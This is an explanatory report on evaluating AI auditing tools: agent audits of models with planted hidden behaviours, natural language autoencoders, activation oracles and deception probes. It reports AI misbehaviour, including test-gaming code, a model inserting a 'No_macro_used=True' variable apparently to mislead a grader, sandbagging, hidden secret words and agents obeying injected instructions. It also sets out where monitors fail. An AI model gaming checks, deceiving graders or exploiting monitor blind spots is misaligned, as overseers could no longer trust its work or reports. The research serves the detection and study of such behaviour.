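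With chat alone, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5 per cent of investigations. Scaffolded text completion raised this to 58.0 per cent, the best result. SAEs added little to the chat-only rate, and honesty steering lowered it to 22.3 per cent.

These figures come from a corrected version of the benchmark. Sheshadri and colleagues published the first results in March 2026, with chat alone at about 37 per cent. They later noticed that some targets kept writing the user's next message. They traced this to a bug in the KTO training data, where about 11 per cent of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's reply. They then retrained the affected models and reran the experiments.

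The static score misranked honesty steering in the strict sense. In the sweep of strengths, it favoured 0.75 over zero, which meant no steering, but agents did much better without steering than with it. The different mix of models can't fully explain this, because honesty steering also lowered the agent's performance by 11 percentage points on document-trained models with SFT confession training, and the researchers had tuned it on models with that kind of training. A different strength might have done less harm, but the researchers could not have learned that from the static score.

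Sheshadri and colleagues report that, more generally, the other tools often fail to improve the agent's results even when they do well in static evaluations. They call this the tool-to-agent gap. The finding compares each tool with chat alone, not with the other tools, so it doesn't by itself mean that the static scores rank the tools wrongly.

### Why useful evidence didn't help

Agents often left a good tool unused or used it badly. In two-thirds of the investigations that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. Scaffolded text completion reliably revealed certain behaviours in document-trained models, but agents with the plain version found those same behaviours only about 15 per cent of the time. When agents used prefilling, they often started the target's reply with words it would probably have said anyway, although the tool is meant to draw out replies the model wouldn't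 usually give. Scaffolding helps because the helper model does this work for the agent.

Noisy evidence also misled agents. Honesty-steered models tend to admit to misbehaviour they don't have, and the agents spent their time on the difference between the steered and unsteered replies. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from them, such as self-preservation, which agents without Petri almost never raised. Agents with summaries found some behaviours that Petri had exposed but missed others that they would normally have found by chatting.

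In other cases the agent had the right evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. When one target can't solve a programming problem, it writes code that just returns the answers the tests expect. The SAE tool showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong clue, but agents then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Another target becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation continues. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

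Another limitation of static evaluations is that they measure how much a tool reveals, while an investigator benefits only from what chatting with the model would not have revealed. A tool that exposed flattery in every output would pass both static tests but add almost nothing to the agent's success, because flattery is already easy to find by chatting.

The scoring may also understate the harm from noise. The agent gets ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones, so false leads only waste its time. A company deciding whether to release a model would have to investigate all ten suspicions or choose among them.

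### Tools tuned on easier models

The researchers tuned the white-box tools on 12 models, all of which had the milder SFT confession training. The tools worked best on similar models, raising average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on document-trained models with SFT confession training. They lowered average success on the harder targets, by 3.5 percentage points for document-trained models and 3.8 for transcript-trained ones.

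The static score was a fair guide on one kind of model but a poor one on another. This drift came from the change in conditions, since nobody had pushed the score to an extreme. Someone who had tested the tools only on the easier models would have reported a useful gain and recommended tools that made other audits worse.

Tuning may be only part of the cause. The KTO models could contain less for these tools to find, in which case no filter setting would have helped. Repeating the sweeps on KTO models would distinguish between these explanations. Some of the 12 tuning models may also be among those that showed the gain, which would make the gain look larger than it would be on new models.

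How well black-box tools worked also depended on how the model was trained. Scaffolded text completion was especially effective on document-trained models, probably because they had learned their behaviour from plain text. The hardest group was the transcript-trained models with KTO confession training. On these, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. The average success rate across tools was 22.2 per cent in this group and 51.3 per cent in the easiest group.

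One commenter on the post by Sheshadri and colleagues was very surprised that confession training hurt white-box tools about as much as black-box ones. The training had targeted only what the model says, so tools that read its activations should have had an advantage. The commenter considered this significant evidence against using these interpretability tools for auditing. Another commenter agreed about today's tools but not about interpretability tools in general, arguing that researchers have explored only a small part of what could be done with a model's internals.

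### How much of the gap comes from the test

For several tools, the static evaluation and the agent did not work from the same material:

| Tool | Material in the static evaluation | Material for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | One prompt, "What is your goal?" | 50 prompts |
| Activation oracle | The same single prompt | 50 prompts |
| Logit lens | The same single prompt | 50 prompts |
| Honesty steering | Replies to preset questions | Replies to the agent's own questions |
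| Text completion | 50 continuations of the word "Dear" | Continuations of whatever the agent writes |
| Petri | 50 summaries | The same 50 summaries, with full transcripts on request |

Part of the gap could therefore come from the choice of prompts. An SAE might show a clear clue on the prompt "What is your goal?" that is much harder to spot among the results for 50 prompts. Researchers could fix this by testing the tool on exactly what the agent will see. Petri was already tested on the same material the agents saw, and they still misread it, so different prompts can't be the whole explanation.

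The investigator was also a small model, and a stronger one might call the right tool more often and recognise false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the advantage of scaffolding to shrink as agents improve. But the single-turn evaluation used the same small model. When that model could guess the behaviour from the tool's output in one prompt but missed it in a full investigation, it could interpret the evidence and failed because of how it ran the investigation.

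Newer models are not always good investigators either. *How good are slop vestigators* tested several on MessageBoardAuditBench, a different task in which a model searches a body of data and reports what it finds. The best, Claude Opus 5, averaged 51.5 per cent. GPT-6 Astra scored only 38.4 per cent, below the older GPT-5.6 Sol at 48.6 per cent, partly because Astra was worse at choosing which findings to report. When the testers asked for a longer report, its coverage rose by 6 percentage points, more than any other model's. As in the AuditBench failures, the model had found more than its conclusions showed. But the task did not compare auditing tools, so it can't show whether a stronger agent would close the gap on AuditBench.

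### Whether a planted behaviour is a fair test

Agent success is a much better measure than a static score, but it is still a proxy. Developers want to find behaviour that arose by accident in ordinary training, but a model organism acquired its behaviour from brief training on that behaviour alone. Such training can leave obvious traces in the activations, even on unrelated text, which would make white-box tools look better than they are.

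In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training recipe matters. They used two small open models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, and three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They planted each behaviour with seven recipes and adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a tool could seem to work better on one model just because that model's behaviour was stronger.

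The training recipe still made a large difference to what the tools could find. The most realistic recipe added the behaviour to OLMo's original data for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Models trained this way were the hardest or second-hardest to interpret with activation oracles and steering, for essentially every behaviour and base model.

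Szablewski and colleagues then had clean models from the other model family imitate the answers of the trained ones. The imitators showed the behaviour about as often as the originals, but activation oracles identified it only 16.3 per cent of the time, compared with 41.1 per cent for the models trained directly. The rate was 5.6 per cent for imitators of models that had learned the behaviour through DPO. Imitators may be harder to audit because they learn from a model's normal writing and never see the unnatural texts that researchers use to plant a behaviour.

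The researchers found no simple rule for making a test harder. Mixing unrelated text into the training data is a common way to make a model organism more realistic. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the behaviour clearly harder to identify in two, clearly easier in two, and about equally hard in four. The order of difficulty also varied by behaviour, tool and base model. Shuffling the training data had little effect, so these differences were not just training noise.

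Success on one set of model organisms is therefore a weak guide to success on another. The study does not directly show which tool would do best on which set, because it scored the tools on different scales. The models were also tiny, and the best results generally came from comparing a model with its original version before training, which an auditor of a newly released model may not have.

Planted behaviours can also make a test unrealistically hard. Training a model on a narrow task may damage its other abilities, and Wang, Bau and Wallace (*How to Train Your Model Organism*, 2026) argue that a damaged model is a poor substitute for the capable ones auditors care about. In 19 of the OLMo models from the *Lottery* study, they found that the logit lens revealed planted behaviour more clearly when a model had kept more of its general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76.

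Wang and colleagues also trained 163 medical models with biases linked to a patient's sex, age or race, such as choosing a lower dose for Asian patients, and had an agent audit them. The relationship between a model's quality and the visibility of its bias now depended on the type of bias. A white-box tool revealed more about the bias in race-biased models that had kept more medical knowledge, but less about the bias in sex-biased models that had kept more chat ability. All three white-box tools helped the agent find the race bias, while steering made it worse at finding the age bias. The links with model quality are correlations, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that repairing a damaged model would change what an audit finds.

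One simple measure did track the agent's results well. With black-box access alone, the agent did better on models that mentioned their bias more often in their written reasoning (correlation 0.79). Some of that correlation may reflect differences between the three biases. The measure also predicts which models are easy to audit, but it doesn't show which tool to use.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

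*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) avoided planted behaviour by collecting odd behaviour that models already showed, mostly in real conversations between users and chatbots. An AI agent picked out unexpected responses and looked for their causes by editing the prompt and sampling new answers. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function `randomNum(max, min)`. Its explanation gave the range for the inputs 10 and 2 as 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the agent renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, so the names were causing the mistake.

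Experiments like this provide a checkable answer that nobody had to plant. Karvonen and colleagues gave the conversation and a proposed edit to a second AI model, the predictor, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour substantially. They counted an edit as having an effect if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it changed the rate by at most 15. They left out cases in between. The predictor could consult one tool up to five times, and they measured the tool's value by how much better the predictor did than one that saw only the conversation.

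None of the three tools improved the predictions. These are the AUROC scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma:

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

The predictors were much stronger than AuditBench's investigator, so a weak user is an unlikely explanation. Karvonen and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls and had Claude Fable 5 tune the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but saw no gain.

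The tools changed some of the predictors' answers. The natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences, changed Opus's answer on 16 per cent of the edits that had an effect and 10 per cent of those that had none. Most of these changes were towards "no effect", so Opus's accuracy rose from 74 to 81 per cent on edits that had no effect and fell from 73 to 63 per cent on edits that had one.

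A static evaluation of these descriptions could have given the wrong impression. Karvonen and colleagues had a judge model search them for clues that the edited feature caused the behaviour. It found at least one for 47 per cent of the edits that had an effect and 30 per cent of those that didn't, so the tool's output did contain some evidence. But adding the clues to the predictions Opus had made from the conversation alone raised AUROC by only 0.001, so almost everything useful in them was already visible in the conversation. Explicit statements of the cause would have been more valuable, but the judge found them for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that had an effect.

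Karvonen and colleagues think the tools do better in auditing games because a planted behaviour stands out. If a model has learned to keep a particular word secret, an investigator can look for concepts in the activations that appear nowhere in the conversation. In the `randomNum` case, nothing stood out because the names `max` and `min` were already in the prompt. The difficulty was knowing that they had caused the mistake.

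The two tests therefore measure how well tools help with different tasks. An auditor in AuditBench has to discover an unknown behaviour, while Karvonen's predictor already knows the behaviour and has to judge a possible cause. A tool could be useful for the first task and useless for the second. The predictors also couldn't edit the prompt or steer the model, since that would have meant running the experiment, so the result doesn't cover tools that work by intervention. Karvonen's test includes only behaviours with a clear cause that a prompt edit could reveal, so it may leave out the cases where looking inside a model helps most.

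Karvonen and colleagues accept that their test is a proxy, because anyone with access to the model could run the edit and see what happens. Developers also use interpretability tools on questions that no such experiment can settle, such as whether a model privately recognised that it was being tested. The researchers regard failure on the checkable questions as a bad sign for the harder ones.

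## Natural language autoencoders trained to reconstruct activations

The output of a natural language autoencoder (NLA) is easier to read than that of most auditing tools because it is ordinary English. But like an SAE, an NLA is trained to reconstruct activations, so a better training score doesn't necessarily mean a more useful description.

An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a description of it. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic train the pair to minimise

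$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|_2^2$$

where $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the description and $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to a small error. In Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, the company counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, since nobody can check directly what an activation encodes.

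A verbaliser that starts as an unmodified copy of the target model writes nonsense, so the verbaliser and reconstructor are first trained on summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation. After this training, the NLA explains 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to 60 to 80 per cent for three Claude models.

### Use in audits before release

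Anthropic uses NLAs to examine new models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. In one such conversation, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, as if the model had inferred that the user was a Russian speaker. This led the auditors to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not.

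In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a script after being told not to, and added a variable called `No_macro_used=True`. The descriptions presented the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model's output never mentioned a grader.

The descriptions often get details wrong, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes that recur over several tokens and then check them with another method. They also gave an NLA to an investigator agent auditing a model with a hidden aim of pleasing reward models. Agents with an NLA could find the root cause without seeing the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of individual quirks the agents found. The audit was a downstream success, but it tested only one planted behaviour.

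### What reconstruction does not require

The loss does not require the description to be readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalisers gradually began to write garbled text while their reconstruction scores rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now also penalise the verbaliser for moving too far from the writing style it learned in the warm start.

The verbaliser can also lower the error by repeating the text that the model was reading, since the reconstructor can recompute much of the activation from it. This doesn't help an auditor, who already has the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that a reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, explained 64 per cent of the variance. They also trained an NLA that received activations from 12 consecutive tokens. It explained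 about 80 per cent, and its descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens word for word, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. Its test scores were mostly no worse, so the copying had not yet done much harm.

NLAs do more than copy the input text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied one NLA to three versions of a model, each fine-tuned to hide a different secret word. The NLA gave a different answer for each version, even though the text was identical.

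A description can also be wrong and still help the reconstructor. One NLA description named a Korean chronicle that the text never mentioned, but the text was about Korean historical records, so the name still pointed to roughly the right activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that reconstruction tests only whether a description contains enough information to identify an activation, not whether the description is true.

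*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this distinction by scoring descriptions with a released NLA's own reconstructor. The correct activation's description scored higher than descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than a copy of itself with one claim made false only 60.2 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

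With 35 items and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is compatible with guessing or with a modest ability to tell true from false. The test also assumes that the original description was true. Since NLAs often make false claims, some comparisons may have been between two false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was noisy. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

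### Test scores over 500 iterations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had good reason to use reconstruction to measure progress. On five tests with known answers, the scores of their natural language autoencoders (NLAs) rose along with explained variance for all three Claude models. But when they retrained verbalisers from four stages of training to answer questions, those from later stages did not always do better, and the warm-started version sometimes beat versions with more training.

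Bazzani and Mossing designed tests closer to an auditor's work. (Mossing also worked on the original NLA paper.) They trained NLAs on activations from layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using the original recipe and three others with wider inputs. They trained each recipe with three random seeds, for 500 iterations of reinforcement learning per run.

The latent-knowledge tests cover facts that Qwen seems to encode but can't reliably report: a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and an essay writer's native language. Qwen usually answered more accurately from the NLA's descriptions than from the text itself.

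The hint test uses 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marks the correct answer to the first 30 and a wrong answer to the last. When Qwen gets the last one wrong, a judge reads the NLA's description and estimates whether the square caused the mistake. Bazzani and Mossing determine whether it did by also asking Qwen the question without the square.

Every score improved greatly in the first 100 iterations. After that, reconstruction kept improving but the tests diverged:

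| Test | What the description should reveal | After iteration 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Historical period | When the author of a passage was writing | Falls |
| Mathematics | A plausible method behind an answer given without written reasoning | Falls |
| Blogger's age | The author's age group | Roughly flat |
| Hint influence | Whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | Roughly flat |
| Secret word | A word that the model learned to hide | Rises for most of training |
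| Injected concept | A concept that researchers added to the activations | Rises for most of training |

Reconstruction therefore ranks the early and late versions of the same NLA correctly for finding a secret word but incorrectly for identifying a historical period. The mathematics result is harder to interpret because the judge checks only whether a method is plausible, and the model may have used a different one.

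In another test, Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen to look up a fact with a broken tool and kept the cases where it invented an answer without saying so. The judge then checked whether the NLA's descriptions revealed the invention. Results varied so much between seeds that the researchers did not use this test to compare recipes.

They instead used it to study the effect of averaging activations over several tokens, which reduces the work of examining long transcripts. Averaging helped reveal fabrications, as long as the window stayed within the invented passage, but it made secret words harder to find. An auditor would need different settings for finding fabrications and finding secret words.

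### Why some scores stopped rising

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that some information may not be in the activations. This fits the hint and age tests, where changing the recipe made no difference either, and the finding by Karvonen and colleagues that NLAs did not help to predict the effects of prompt edits. Even Claude Opus 4.8 was much worse at judging a blogger's age from the text than at identifying the historical period or native language.

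However, information missing from Qwen's activations can't explain the falling scores. Qwen did not change while the NLA trained, so any information the NLA extracted from the activations at iteration 100 was still in them at iteration 500.

The falls fit better with another of their suggestions, that the information is present but contributes little to reconstruction. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, so a detail that lowers the error can displace one that an auditor would want. This is the most likely explanation, but the evidence is indirect because Bazzani and Mossing did not measure how much a remark about the historical period contributes to reconstruction. One could test this by deleting such remarks and measuring the change in error, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with false claims.

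The rising scores suggest that reconstruction rewards reporting secret words and injected concepts, and that the NLA was still learning to do it. More training might improve this reporting, though the experiment can't show how long the gains would continue.

### Rewarding true claims

To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing trained three of their NLAs for another 50 iterations with an extra reward. Claude Opus 4.8 read the original text and four possible continuations, and scored each description's accuracy from 1 to 9. They added

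$$0.0213 \times \frac{s-5}{4}$$

to the reconstruction reward, where $s$ is the judge's score. They chose the constant so that accuracy accounted for about half of the variation in the total reward.

The descriptions became much more accurate about the text. The NLAs became less sensitive to injected concepts but did not get meaningfully worse on the other tests.

An earlier attempt to penalise false claims throughout training failed because the NLA learned to avoid errors by giving vaguer descriptions. For a text announcing a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the penalty described an academic event "likely" in a "university setting", which was correct but uninformative. With the short phase, the judged vagueness of the descriptions rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

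The accuracy gain may be smaller than it looks, since Opus both gave the reward and graded the final claims. The reward covers only claims that the judge can check against the text or its likely continuations. Claims about the model's inner state don't affect the reward, although these are the claims that auditors most need to trust.

Another option is to change what the NLA reconstructs. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina et al., 2026) trained NLAs on the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's. These NLAs were better at recovering secret words from models they had not been trained on. Subtracting the original model's activations removes much of what the two models share, so a larger share of the reconstruction error depends on what fine-tuning changed.

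### Stronger models

The fall after iteration 100 appeared in one small audited model, and nobody has shown that it happens in the NLAs Anthropic uses on Claude. Averaging over 12 runs makes it less likely that a single odd seed caused it. But the published error bands reflect the choice of test items, so they don't show how much the fall varied from run to run.

Some of these tests would need to change for a stronger model. Opus 4.8 can identify the historical period and native language from the text much more accurately than Qwen can, so these facts are hardly latent knowledge for Opus. Testing an NLA for Opus would require other facts that the model represents but can't report. The hint test transfers more easily because it works on any model that sometimes follows misleading hints.

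### Activation oracles and their blind spots

Unlike NLAs, activation oracles answer specific questions about an activation. They learn from about a million examples with known answers, but in more than half of these the task is to produce words near the point where the activation was taken. An oracle can therefore do well in training by recovering the surrounding text.

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* tested whether oracles could do more than this. The researchers found 54 short phrases that a model had written both when solving a complete problem and when solving one with information missing. Because the words were identical, the oracle could distinguish the two versions only from the activations. It gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases, and never correctly reported that information was missing. It did better with a weak "pirate" direction added to the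 activations, detecting it before the model's text visibly changed.

An oracle's accuracy also depends on how researchers question it. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that four oracles named a model's secret word in 17 to 65 per cent of cases. Having the oracles score a list of 20 candidate words raised accuracy for all four, and more than doubled it for one. An auditor could not use the oracles' stated confidence to pick out the correct answers.

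In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that oracles were worse at identifying a model's secret word when trained on that model's activations. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a word without saying it, and trained an oracle on each copy. An oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word 94 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret word and 35 per cent for those trained on a copy with the same one.

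The blind spot was specific to the word. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. A linear probe could still detect the secret word inside the oracles that failed to name it. Undoing the oracle's training in some of its middle layers partly restored the answer, so the oracle had the information but had learned not to report it. The blind spot was much weaker for models trained to refuse all questions about their secret, though every oracle did worse on those models. These results come from one base model and five words.

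A likely cause is that the secret left a trace in nearly all of the oracle's training activations but did not help answer the training questions, so the oracle learned to ignore it. In principle, an NLA could develop the same fault. If a hidden concept adds the same component to every activation, the reconstructor can learn to supply that component every time, so mentioning the concept in the verbaliser's description would not improve the reconstruction. In Anthropic's auditing test, the NLA still revealed the model's hidden aim, even though it started as a copy of that model. An auditor can guard against the problem by also using a reader trained on the model from before any fine-tuning that might have hidden something.

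## Deception probes scored by AUROC

Unlike an activation oracle, a linear probe doesn't require its user to choose a question about each conversation. It also reuses activations that the model has already computed, so a developer can run one on every reply with little extra compute. Researchers hope to use such probes to detect when a model says something it believes to be false, and they usually compare the probes by AUROC. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), for example, uses AUROC as its main measure because it studies how cleanly honest and deceptive activations separate. It leaves strict limits on false alarms to future work.

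### Training on honest and dishonest pairs

Models rarely lie spontaneously, so researchers usually use instructions to create a contrast between honesty and deception. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used a design from Apollo Research. They presented each of 306 true statements as a reply by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, under two system prompts, one describing the assistant as honest and the other as deceptive. They cut the last five words of each statement, so that it could still have ended in a truth or a lie, and recorded activations only for the remaining words. These words are the same under both prompts, so the probe has to rely on what the instruction changed in the model's activations.

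They found the probe's direction in two ways. The mass-mean method subtracts the average honest activation from the average deceptive one:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{deceptive}} - \mu_{\text{honest}}$$

A reply's score is then $\theta^{T}x$, where $x$ is its activation. Logistic regression instead learns the weights that best separate the two groups. Each method can use the last token or average over all tokens, and logistic regression can also learn how much to weight each token, for a total of five probes.

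### What a monitor needs

A deployed monitor runs on unlabelled conversations, and someone has to deal with every alarm. The developer must choose a threshold in advance. The false-positive rate is the share of honest replies that score above the threshold, and the true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of deceptive replies that do. To measure recall at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, a researcher sets the threshold so that 1 per cent of the honest examples score above it, then calculates the share of deceptive examples that do. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* notes that this measure can matter more than AUROC when monitoring is costly.

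The two measures are related. If honest and deceptive scores follow normal curves with the same spread, then

$$\text{recall} = \Phi\left(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}) + \Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR})\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and FPR is the false-positive rate. An AUROC of 0.95 sounds excellent, but at 1 per cent false alarms it corresponds to a recall of only 50 per cent. An AUROC of 0.72 corresponds to 7 per cent. Real scores can be worse than this. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors that read a model's activations, found several kinds of attack where AUROC was high but detection was far below what normal curves would give.

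### Three behaviours on familiar and new data

Bajwa and Poesio also trained probes for high-stakes situations, where a model's actions could have serious consequences, and for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim. They tested all the probes on held-out examples of the training kind and on data from elsewhere:

| Behaviour | AUROC, familiar data | AUROC, new data | Recall at 1% false alarms, familiar data | Recall at 1% false alarms, new data |
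|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.948–1.000 | 0.571–0.722 | Too few examples | 1.8–7.5% |
| High stakes | 0.885–0.996 | 0.686–0.774 | 31–94% | 2.3–7.3% |
| Sycophancy | 0.928–0.976 | 0.802–0.879 | 60–87% | 1.8–20% |

Sycophancy probes lost the least because their new data, a set of arithmetic claims, used the same template as the training examples. The new deception data combined two sets, AI Liar and Roleplaying. In AI Liar's 54 examples, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive answers have identical wording and only the situation differs. Four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on this set. In Roleplaying's 742 examples, a character with a reason to lie answers either honestly or dishonestly, and no probe scored above 0.706.

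The small model may be partly to blame. Apollo's logistic regression probe had scored 0.964 on Roleplaying with a model of 70 billion parameters.

These are the five deception probes on the combined set, which has 398 honest and 398 deceptive examples:

| Probe | AUROC, familiar data | AUROC, new data (95% interval) | Recall at 1% false alarms | Approximate number caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, all tokens | 1.000 | 0.722 (0.69–0.76) | 7.5% | 30 |
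| Mass-mean, last token | 0.948 | 0.696 (0.66–0.73) | 3.3% | 13 |
| Logistic regression, learned weights | 1.000 | 0.685 (0.65–0.72) | 5.5% | 22 |
| Mass-mean, all tokens | 1.000 | 0.679 (0.64–0.72) | 1.8% | 7 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.996 | 0.571 (0.53–0.61) | 2.3% | 9 |

The last-token mass-mean probe had a slightly higher AUROC than the learned-weights probe (0.696 against 0.685), but the learned-weights probe caught more deception (5.5 against 3.3 per cent recall). These results don't show that AUROC misranked the probes, because the AUROC intervals overlap almost completely and Bajwa and Poesio give no intervals for recall. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, the threshold depends on about four of the 398 honest examples, those with the highest scores, so a different sample could easily have moved it.

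The evidence for a reversal is stronger in the high-stakes results, where the probe with the higher AUROC had the lower recall. The mass-mean probe on all tokens had an AUROC of 0.737 (0.72–0.75) and a recall of 2.3 per cent, while logistic regression on the last token had 0.686 (0.67–0.70) and 5.5 per cent. The AUROC intervals do not overlap. Of about 1,490 high-stakes examples, logistic regression caught roughly 82 and the mass-mean probe 34. Recall again has no interval, but the difference is about 48 examples rather than a handful.

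AUROC on familiar data was also misleading. Logistic regression on the last token scored higher than mass-mean on the last token on familiar data (0.996 against 0.948) but lower on new data (0.571 against 0.696), and the intervals did not overlap in either comparison. Someone who tested only on held-out training data would have chosen the probe that did worse on new data. AUROC on familiar data was little help in choosing a layer, since it was at least 0.996 for every layer from 11 to 20.

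The direction with the highest AUROC wasn't always the best for steering either. Logistic regression on all tokens detected high-stakes conversations better than mass-mean did, but adding the mass-mean direction to the activations had about four times as much effect on whether the model judged a conversation to be high-stakes as adding the logistic regression direction. On the new data, adding either direction hardly changed the model's own replies.

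Even the best deception probe would make a poor alarm on its own. Suppose 100 of a model's 100,000 exchanges are deceptive. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and recall of 7.5 per cent, the probe catches seven or eight deceptive exchanges and wrongly flags 999 honest ones, so fewer than one alarm in 130 is real. Even if a probe caught all 100 at the same false-alarm rate, ten out of eleven alarms would still be false. A 1 per cent false-alarm rate may therefore be too high for detecting rare behaviour.

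### Why probes fail on other kinds of deception

A probe could fail on new data because the model represents each kind of deception differently, or because the probe has learned the wrong cue. Yoo and Skapars (2026) found evidence that the probe learns the wrong cue in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. Using the same small Llama model, they trained a probe on Roleplaying and tested it on two datasets about concealing insider trading and one about sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on the insider-trading sets and 0.606 on sandbagging.

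A further test used only the 100 directions along which the Roleplaying activations varied most, known as principal components. Probes trained on the target datasets using these directions reached AUROCs of 0.936 and 0.950 on insider trading and 0.869 on sandbagging. So the activations still contained the information needed to detect deception, and it lay within directions found from Roleplaying.

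Next, they still trained the probe on Roleplaying but limited it to a few components, added one at a time according to how much each improved AUROC on the target. With 8 to 15 components, the probe nearly matched those trained on the target. The components with the most weight in the original probe did not transfer and seemed to encode surface features of the Roleplaying scenarios.

This search needs labelled examples of the new deception, which a monitor's developer wouldn't have. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model read the examples at each end of a component and judge whether the contrast would carry over. Using just the 19 best-rated components raised AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading set, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. All these results come from one model and one source dataset.

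A probe's AUROC also depends on the instructions used to create the contrast. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of honest and dishonest instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6 per cent of the variance in AUROC, while none of the other three factors explained more than 3 per cent. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0 per cent.

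With the usual instructions to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, the probe scored an AUROC of 0.374 on one part of MASK, a benchmark in which models come under pressure to lie. This is worse than guessing, and means the probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the probe flagged a truthful answer that the model, speaking for Boeing, gave to a damaging question. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The probe also flagged harmless fiction. With instructions about lying under pressure, AUROC on the same data rose to 0.697.

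Over ten datasets, the probe using the usual instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689, the best single alternative 0.721, and the best probe for each dataset 0.797. The last figure is optimistic because the researchers chose each probe using the same data they scored it on. When they chose a probe on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half, it still ranked first 45 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent by chance. They recommend that developers decide which type of deception concerns them and train a probe for it. They also say that matched probes reduce false alarms, but they measured only AUROC, which can't show whether this holds at a strict threshold.

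A probe trained on a poorly chosen contrast can detect the wrong property with a perfect AUROC. In *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, Sinha (2026) studied AI agents that read text containing an attacker's hidden instructions. A probe trained to separate unsafe runs from all others distinguished attacked runs from clean ones with an AUROC of 1.000, even when the agent ignored the attack. Before the agent acted, the probe predicted whether an attacked agent would obey with an AUROC of only 0.672. Sinha then trained probes only on attacked runs, so that detecting an attack no longer helped. The best reached 0.853, but a simple classifier reading the visible text did just as well (0.855).

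### From a score to an alarm

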